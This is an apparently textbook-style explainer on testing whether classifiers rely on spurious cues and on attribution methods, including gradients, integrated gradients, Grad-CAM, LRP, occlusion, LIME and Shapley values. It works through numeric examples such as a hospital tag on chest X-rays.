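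On the toxic comments, all ten candidate cues passed on both models. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67, the largest effect in the experiment, but most people would call insults a relevant cue because they are part of what makes a comment toxic. The figures overstate each cue's individual effect, because when a comment contained several of the cues, the edit removed them together.

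A cue can be removed only from examples that contain it, and there may be few of these. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, tested whether surface cues affect a model's judgement that a caption is sarcastic about its image. They could add cues to all 1,000 non-sarcastic captions, but of the 1,000 sarcastic captions, only 19 contained an explicit marker to remove, such as "ironic", while 638 had stylistic cues such as hashtags. None of these edits changed the correct label, but some changed the models' answers considerably. Edits involving text inside the image had the largest effect.

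### Removing patches from an image

A common way to remove part of an image is to paint over it, but the model may respond to the grey rectangle this leaves. Researchers call the resulting error missingness bias. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete parts of the image instead of painting over them. Vision transformers split an image into patches, 196 in this case, and process them as a list, so the tester can delete a patch without putting anything in its place. A network trained on complete images might still react to the gap, although Kang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deletion reduces the problem.

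One way to test whether an image classifier relies on cues outside the object is to delete each patch of the image in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. The largest fall outside a box that annotators have drawn around the object is then divided by the largest fall inside it. For example, if the largest fall is 0.12 outside the box and 0.08 inside it, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. A second index uses the average fall in each region, which makes it less sensitive to a single influential patch, such as one that contains a watermark. Deleting patches in this way can also serve as an attribution method.

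Kang and colleagues applied this test to three networks with the same architecture but different training. One had learned from labelled images in the usual way, and the other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned from unlabelled images. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the mean ratio was 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On 12,458 photographs that at least one of them got wrong, the means were between 0.83 and 0.94. Watermarks produced some of the high ratios. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the averages describe few individual images well.

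The box only roughly marks the relevant cues. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the annotator drew the box around a few plants, so the rest of the crop counted as background. Among the correctly classified photographs, space bars, ice-hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had the highest ratios. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, and the network could well be using the table or the players, which are decent evidence of a ping-pong ball and not clearly spurious. Deleting patches one at a time can also miss a cue that several patches share, just as blanking one of two identical tags may change nothing.

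### Withholding a source of input

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and developers usually test this ability on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a model still does well when the tester withholds the images, the text must contain usable cues. Mukhametsharip and colleagues mention that such models do better than chance on questions about diagrams even without the diagrams.

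*Chimera* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 openly available models on diagrams from Wikipedia. In this experiment, it replaced each diagram with a blank image and used only the simplest of its four kinds of question, which is about identifying elements of the diagram. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The models did better than that on average, and some came close to their accuracy with the diagram. Larger models tended to depend less on the text alone.

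One question was which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, a model reasoned that the channel's colour would be distinct from the others and correctly chose teal. Luck could explain one such answer, but not an average well above 25%. Chi and colleagues had already tried to discard questions that a model could answer without the image, so filtering with one model evidently does not remove every textual cue.

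*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in four leading commercial models of late 2025. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images. That ratio doesn't correct for guessing, though. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them would keep 50/80, or about 63%, of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat both the leading vision-language models and radiologists, so the wording of these questions predicts the answers very well. The other models may not use that wording to the same extent, because they had not had this training. In the sarcasm test, three of the four vision-language models that Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested evidently did not use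 an almost perfect cue in the text. They recognised only 8 to 14% of the sarcastic captions, whereas a classifier the researchers trained on the captions alone was right 99.6% of the time.

The result also depends on how the tester withholds the image. When Asadi and colleagues told one model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower than when they left the image out without comment. When they didn't mention the missing image, models often described one that did not exist and reasoned from it. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model then draws on patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing, but they say they have not identified the mechanism. A test that tells the model to guess may therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer.

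One remedy is to discard every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without its image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models on a microscopy benchmark, which left 240 of 1,042 questions, and one model's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The filter itself causes part of that fall. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter removes many questions because of lucky guesses. All three models answered the remaining questions wrongly without the image, which may explain why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from chance.

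Repeating each task is a simple way to check whether a model's correct answers are luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of autumn 2026, this way on 522 visual tasks with the images or videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, so very little of its success came from stable textual cues. Benchmarks differ greatly in how well models can do without the images. In *MMGist* (2026), five recent models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a widely used set of diagrams, from the text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic form of the questions.

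High accuracy without the image shows that a model can answer from the text, but not that it ignores the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that it does. A better test of reliance makes the text and the image suggest different answers. NaturalBench, a benchmark described by Mukhametsharip and colleagues, pairs each question with two images that require opposite answers, so a model that consistently answers from the question alone gets exactly one of the two right.

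### Cues that nobody suspects and cues that matter only sometimes

All of these tests require someone to have an idea of what to change. UNMASK automates part of this by having a language model propose patterns from the training text. On the sentence pairs, it started with 625 proposals, and statistical filters reduced them to the ten that were tested. But each proposal has to be a rule that a short program can check, which excludes cues such as topic or writing style. The search can also miss simple words. On the toxic comments, it found terms for six of the eight identities in the dataset but missed "male" and "female". Kang and colleagues' method doesn't require a named cue, but it does require a box around the object, and it can't detect a spurious cue inside that box.

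A test can also miss a known cue if it uses the wrong examples. Suppose the classifier adds up evidence from the lungs and the tag, and the tag always adds one unit to the raw score. On a film with clearly healthy lungs and a score of −4 without the tag, the tag raises the probability of pneumonia from 1.8% to 4.7%, which doesn't change the diagnosis. On an ambiguous film with a score of −0.5 without the tag, it raises the probability from 38% to 62% and changes the diagnosis. An engineer who tests only clear cases would get a spurious score of zero, while one who tests only films like the second would get a score of one.

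Kang and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern. Among the photographs that at least one network misclassified, the ratio of outside to inside influence was highest when the model's confidence was below 25%. For the network with ordinary training, the mean ratio was 1.13 below 25% confidence and between 0.77 and 0.87 at higher confidence. Very small objects may account for some of the difference, since they lower the confidence and leave little inside the box to delete. For the hospital tag, the engineer can examine this directly by asking radiologists to grade how visible the disease is on each film and reporting the tag's effect separately for each grade.

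## Attribution by gradients and backward propagation

An engineer can test whether the classifier relies on the hospital tag only if she already suspects that it does. An attribution method scores every part of the film, so she can use it without having a particular cue in mind. The methods below work backwards through the classifier from its output to the pixels, so they require access to its weights and internal values.

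### Gradients

The gradient of the output f(x) is a list of slopes, one for each part of the input. The slope for part i, written ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass, starting at the output and combining the slopes between neighbouring layers until it reaches the input. Standard software includes backpropagation because engineers use it to train networks.

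*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to make heatmaps for image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the score. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The heatmap shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for color images, the largest absolute value among the pixel's red, green and blue channels. Computing the heatmap takes a single backward pass.

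A gradient heatmap measures sensitivity. Simonyan and colleagues write that it indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". If the tag's pixels have large gradients, making them slightly brighter or darker would change the score, but removing the tag is a much larger change, and the gradients may not predict its effect. The maps are somewhat related to the objects in photographs. When Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, their error rate in a public competition was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had the advantage of training on annotated object locations.

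### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a pixel's slope is the same for every image, even one in which the pixel is blank. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) suggests that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is actually present. Multiplying each slope by the value of the input takes both into account:

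φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In the investment example, the slopes are 1.05 and 10 whatever the person invested. Multiplying each slope by its input gives the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000. For a linear model, gradient times input therefore measures contribution relative to a baseline of zero, with almost no extra computation. For a deep network, it only approximates that contribution, sometimes badly.

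Multiplying by the input also has side effects, described in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). A pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so if zero stands for black, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background. It also couldn't highlight a tag in black letters, however much the classifier relied on the tag. Sharp edges in the image produce sharp edges in the heatmap, even where the gradient has none, which may make the map look more convincing than it should.

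### SmoothGrad

Gradient heatmaps usually look speckled, with high values at scattered pixels. One possible reason is that the slopes fluctuate over very small distances. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually into a copy that people could not distinguish from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel varied widely. They concluded that an average of the slopes around an image would be more meaningful than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their gradients:

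average gradient = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Here ∇f stands for the whole list of slopes. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the heatmaps changed little beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad therefore requires about 50 backward passes. It still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood of the image instead of at the image alone.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves heatmaps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the new maps more coherent, meaning that they highlighted the object rather than the background. Coherence in this sense is a poor criterion for finding spurious cues. If a classifier relied on the hospital tag, a heatmap that left out the tag would look more coherent but be less faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for a numerical evaluation and that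 the speckles might reflect how the network works. The method can also introduce noise of its own because, as *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out, some of the noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range.

### Saturation

The function that rises and then stays flat, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows where these methods fail. Its formula is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most image networks contain many units of this kind. At the baseline x = 0 the function returns 0. It rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so at x = 2 it also returns 1.

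The slope at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying it by the input also gives 0. SmoothGrad gives 0 too, unless the noise is large enough to push some copies below x = 1. The methods can thus miss the whole rise in the output, a problem researchers call saturation. Saturation could make all three methods miss the hospital tag if the tag is so clear that making it slightly fainter would not change the score.

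### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes to collect the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. The score of part i is

φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α·(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the baseline is a black image, the path consists of copies of the film that gradually brighten from black to the original. The integral is the average slope for part i along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in that part.

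In the saturation example, the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 during the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 during the second half. The average slope is therefore ½. The input changes by 2 in total, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

This is also the full change in the output, as completeness requires. With more than one input part, a small step along the path changes the output by the slope for each part times the step in that part, summed over all parts. These changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) over the whole path, and integrated gradients credits each part with its own terms in the sum, which measure its contribution relative to the baseline x′.

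In practice a program averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Five equally spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give a score of 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Because of completeness, the engineer can check the scores by comparing their sum with the actual change in the output, and add points if the two disagree. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a backward pass, so the method is much slower than a plain gradient.

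The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, where the function already returns 0.5, the example's score falls from 1 to 0.5, and with a baseline of 1.5 it falls to 0. Each score correctly measures the change in output from its own baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black image for photographs. But healthy lungs look dark on a chest X-ray because they contain air, so a black image isn't clearly neutral there. Any pixel with the same value in the X-ray and the baseline also scores zero, which is the black ball problem again.

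For a suspected cue such as the tag, a more natural baseline is the same film with the tag removed. Every pixel outside the tag then scores zero, and by completeness the scores of the tag's pixels add up to the effect of removing it. However, the engineer could get that total by running the classifier on the two films, and she has to suspect the tag first.

The straight path is also a choice. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The first input is smaller all along this path, so it scores 1 and the second scores 0, although setting either input to zero would lower the output by 1. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the inputs could change, give each input ½. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. There are several proofs that integrated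 gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, but Sarpong and Commey note that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The method has turned up suspicious cues. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a classifier that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The scores showed that "how many" contributed to predicting a number, which is sensible, but also that the name "charles" contributed to predicting a yes-or-no answer.

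### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. Filters in the last convolutional layers tend to respond to parts of objects, such as a dog's face, and their maps still show roughly where those parts are.

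Grad-CAM first computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer. The average of these slopes over the cells of map k is its weight w_k. The heatmap value at position p is then

heatmap(p) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k(p) )

where A_k(p) is the response of filter k at p. Suppose there are two maps with weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where the filters respond with 4 and 1, the sum is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where they respond with 1 and 6, it is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the ReLU replaces it with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive part because negative values probably belong to other objects in the image. Without this step the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. The heatmap consequently omits evidence against the class.

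The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It roughly measures contribution, since it multiplies a slope by the strength of a response, but the values don't add up to the output. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. For the network's first guess, the error rate with these boxes was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% using gradient heatmaps on the same network.

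Grad-CAM's main weakness is its low resolution. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells, so for an image of 224 × 224 pixels each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software then smoothly enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image, which hides how coarse it is. A bright patch in the corner of an X-ray could come from the tag, a shoulder or the edge of the film. In a photograph the network labelled "tiger cat", Grad-CAM located the cat but didn't show which details distinguished it from other kinds of cat.

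To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. The product highlighted the cat's stripes. But they found that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical images for "cat" and "dog", so the fine detail in the product is not specific to the class.

Averaging the slopes over positions can also mislead. For example, a filter may respond to printed letters anywhere on the film, even though only letters in the top left corner raise the score. The average slope is then positive, so Grad-CAM also highlights letters at the bottom right, which had no effect on the prediction.

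### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide up the output itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score, which they call its relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time. A unit that has received relevance R divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one supplied:

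R_i = R · (a_i · w_i) / Σ_k (a_k · w_k)

Here a_i is the value of input i and w_i is its weight. If an input feeds several units, its score is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The shares a unit passes back add up to its R, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

A unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 gets 1 × 3 = 3 from the first input and 2 × (−1) = −2 from the second, so its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1 × 3/1 = 3 and 1 × (−2)/1 = −2, which add up to 1.

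LRP measures how much each input contributes to a prediction. Bach and colleagues stress that it needs no second image for comparison, although the proportional rule in effect compares each input with zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimate that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but someone has to design a suitable rule for every type of layer.

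The basic rule produces very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.4, the inputs contribute 3 and −2.8, which sum to 0.2. The rule then splits a relevance of 1 into 15 and −14. These scores still sum to 1, but the rule has to divide them further at the next layer. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies.

The first adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.3, the inputs receive 6 and −5.6. These add up to 0.4, so 0.6 of the relevance is lost. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes ε as absorbing relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory.

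The second remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately, so near-cancellation does no harm. The positive inputs share α·R and the negative inputs share β·R, with α + β = 1, so the shares still add up to R. For the unit with contributions 3 and −2, the results are as follows.

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |
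| α = ½, β = ½ | ½ | ½ |

Every row adds up to 1, so conservation alone does not determine the scores. In the last row, the second input appears to support the output, although it lowered the output. Setting β = 0 produces clean heatmaps with no negative values, but it hides inputs that the model uses. For the model that subtracts the brightness of an empty corner from that of a lung region, this setting would give the corner a score of zero.

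Practitioners often combine the rules, so readers of an LRP heatmap need to know which ones produced it. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule in the final layer and the α-β rule in the convolutional layers of networks that classify tissue images.

LRP is also closer to gradient methods than its description suggests. Ancona and colleagues prove that if ReLU is the only nonlinear function in a network, the ε rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. The basic rule therefore fails on the saturation example. At x = 2 the ReLU returns 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 in the formula, which receives all the relevance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* counts LRP among the methods that deal with saturation, but in this example LRP does so only if the analyst passes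 the constant's share on to the input, an option that Bach and colleagues mention.

Passing on the constants' shares creates a different problem, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

These two networks return the same output for every input. Both return 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. If all the relevance goes to the inputs, their scores at that point are 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Someone refused a loan has reason to object if the explanation depends on how the bank's programmers implemented the same function. The difference matters less to a researcher who wants to understand the calculation inside one particular network.

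### Versions for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Gradient methods score each number, and the sum of these scores is the token's score. For integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. This vector does not correspond to any word, and neither do most points on the path from the baseline to the input, so the method depends on the network's behaviour at inputs that did not occur in training.

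LRP needs new rules for transformers because of attention, the operation by which one token's vector takes in information from others. Attention multiplies the content from each token by a weight, and the model computes both from the tokens. LRP's original rule divides a sum with fixed weights and doesn't determine how to divide such a product. An early application, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP to score the attention heads, the units that carry out this operation, but didn't continue back to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the blocks between the attention layers.

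Several papers from 2026 use AttnLRP, a set of propagation rules that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies it to the errors of language models. It propagates the difference between the raw scores of two possible next tokens, which helps explain why the model preferred one to the other. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a closely related version as the input times a modified gradient, which still takes one backward pass.

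Papers differ on whether these scores add up to the output, a property called conservation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) follows AttnLRP and presents the method as conservative, while *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* says AttnLRP relaxes conservation. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) identify a likely reason in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They adopt Achtibat and colleagues' approximation for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, and describe it as stable but not conservative. It is therefore safer to check the sum than to assume it equals the output.

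Other recent work extends the older methods. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that software keeps for backpropagation, so that developers don't have to implement LRP separately for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for token positions, and *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients layer by layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between LRP and the effect of removing one part. Some disagreement is expected because a part's contribution and the effect of removing it are different quantities.

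Researchers still often compare other methods with plain gradients and integrated gradients. Jantsch and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, using questions about a paragraph of text. They measured the probability of the correct next token when only the highest-scoring tokens were kept, and subtracted its probability when those tokens were removed. The difference, in percentage points, was −3 for the gradient, 29 for gradient times input, 62 for integrated gradients and 2 for a random ranking. Their own method, which needs one forward and one backward pass, scored 75. But averaging the model's attention weights scored 72, and the comparison didn't include LRP. The test removes tokens by setting their vectors to zero, which may favour methods that use zero as the baseline.

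## Attribution by removing parts of the input

If the hospital rents its classifier from a company that keeps the weights secret, the engineer can't compute gradients, but she can still send in altered films and compare the model's outputs. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only this kind of access. They remove parts of the input, run the model again, and turn the changes in its output into one score per part. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods follow this pattern. They differ in how they remove a part, which output they record and how they summarise the results.

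Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. With all parts present, v is the ordinary output f(x). For now, an absent part takes its value from the baseline x′, so with no parts present v is f(x′).

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part at a time, and the score of part i is the resulting fall in the output:

φ_i = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image network recognised the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter response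 in the last convolutional layer came from the lettering on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee much influence on the output. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates objects, though they show these maps for only three photographs.

A region's score is negative if covering it raises the output. The map also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares between 10 and 90 pixels wide, and judged 35 pixels to be a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The best size depends on the cue. A square much larger than the hospital tag would also cover part of the shoulder, and a much smaller one might leave enough lettering to identify the hospital.

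Occlusion takes little compute, since it runs the model once for each part and once on the original input. But it can miss parts that have the same effect on the prediction, like the two identical tags described earlier.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random groups of parts and fits a small linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. The program first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with different parts masked and runs the classifier on each copy. A list z of ones and zeros records which parts a copy still has. Finally, the program fits a linear model to the outputs:

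g(z) = b₀ + b₁·z₁ + … + b_d·z_d

The coefficient b_i is the score of part i. To find the coefficients, the program minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies and f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z. The weight π(z) makes copies that resemble the original count for more. It equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. For example, if D² is the number of masked parts and σ is about 1.2, each masked part halves the weight. The term Ω(g) penalises long explanations. In practice the user sets a maximum number of parts, and the program selects that many and fits the linear model to them alone.

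Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but an explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes. They also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. In one explanation, high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

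The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain. A chest X-ray classifier that relied on the overall brightness of the film would pose the same problem. The linear model may also fit badly if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even among close copies. Users can check for this by having the program measure the fit on the masked copies.

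### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint profit among players. For a model, the parts are the players and the output is the profit. Suppose that the parts of a film appear one at a time in a random order. Each part changes the output when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

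φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of parts that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and n is the total number of parts. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S appear before i. With three parts, this factor is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one part, and 1/3 when S has both other parts.

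Shapley values satisfy completeness, because whatever order the parts are added in, the changes in output add up to the full difference between f(x) and the output with no parts. Two parts that have the same effect when added to any set of other parts receive equal scores, and a part that never changes the output receives zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley values are the only scores with all these properties. The proof takes v, the output for each set of parts, as given, so it doesn't determine how to remove a part.

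*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a group of methods for approximating Shapley values. One of its examples shows how these values differ from occlusion. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives each symptom −3. In the Shapley calculation, a symptom contributes 5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second, so its average is 1. The values for the two symptoms add up to the model's output of 2.

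Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for this output between the symptoms. They asked another 52 to divide $5 among three men. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the payment depended only on the best score, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested, including LIME. This supports Shapley values as a way to share credit, which is what Shapley designed them for. It is weaker evidence that they are useful to an engineer who wants to know what happens when a tag appears on a healthy patient's film.

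The main practical problem is the number of model runs. Exact Shapley values generally require the output for every set of parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty parts already need about a million runs, and an image with 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹. One solution is to average the changes over a random sample of the orders.

Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed for any type of model, fits a linear model as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the n parts has the weight

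(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) )

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. With four parts, the weight is 1/4 for a copy that keeps one or three parts and 1/8 for a copy that keeps two. So a copy with almost everything masked counts as much as one with almost nothing masked, whereas LIME gives the former very little weight. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete input and to the fully masked one, which forces the linear model to match the output exactly at both and so ensures completeness. With all 2ⁿ copies the fit returns the exact Shapley values, and with a sample it estimates them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests it needed fewer runs than sampling orders to reach a similar accuracy.

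Shapley values are easier to compute for some types of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. TreeSHAP, a method for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every set of inputs.

The weights in the linear fit largely determine what it measures. Covert and colleagues show that a fit without a penalty reproduces occlusion if only the original and the copies with one part missing have weight. If all copies have equal weight, it gives Banzhaf values, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting. These average a part's effect over all sets of the other parts, instead of over all orders as Shapley values do. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it finds at least one of three tags and 0 otherwise. On a film with all three, each tag's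 Shapley value is 1/3. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, because it changes the output in only one of the four combinations of the other two. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, so they do not satisfy completeness. With only two parts, Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same.

### A lesion and a tag

A small example shows how much the methods can disagree about a spurious cue. Suppose a classifier measures how clearly a film shows a lesion and how clearly it shows the hospital tag, and outputs the larger of the two:

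f = max(lesion, tag)

On one film, the lesion measures 1 and the tag measures 0.9, so the model outputs 1. The baseline is a film with neither, (0, 0), for which the model outputs 0. The model outputs 1 with the lesion alone and 0.9 with the tag alone. Integrated gradients, which averages the output's slopes along the path from the baseline to the film, is included for comparison.

| Method | Lesion | Tag | What the scores measure |
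|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | Effect of a very small change to each part |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | Contribution when both parts grow from zero in proportion |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | Effect of removing each part from this film |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | Average effect of adding each part, over both orders |
| Linear fit with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.45 | Average difference between copies with and without each part |

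Every number in the table is correct. The gradient with respect to the tag is zero because making the tag slightly clearer or fainter leaves its value below the lesion's, so the output stays at 1. Integrated gradients also gives the tag zero because the lesion's value stays above the tag's all the way from the baseline, so the lesion accounts for the whole rise in the output.

Occlusion gives the tag a score of 0 because the output stays at 1 when the tag is removed and the lesion remains. The lesion scores only 0.1 because the output is still 0.9 when the lesion is removed and the tag remains. An engineer who saw just these two scores might think that neither part mattered much, but removing both would reduce the output to 0.

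The Shapley values average each feature's contribution over two orders. If the lesion comes first, it adds 1 and the tag then adds nothing. If the tag comes first, it adds 0.9 and the lesion then adds 0.1. The Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for the lesion and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for the tag. The tag's 0.45 is an average of 0.9 and 0, and adding or removing the tag doesn't change the output by 0.45 on any of these films.

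The linear fit uses all four versions of the film. The outputs average 0.95 for versions with the tag and 0.5 for those without it, a difference of 0.45. The fitted model is 0.225 + 0.55·z₁ + 0.45·z₂, which predicts 1.225 for the original film. The model is wrong by 0.225 on every version, because no linear function can reproduce a maximum of this kind.

LIME would usually give less weight to the versions with missing parts. If each missing part halves the weight, the scores fall to 0.4 for the lesion and 0.3 for the tag. As the kernel width σ shrinks further, the explanation becomes more local and the scores approach the occlusion scores of 0.1 and 0, so a user can make the tag disappear from the explanation by choosing a smaller σ.

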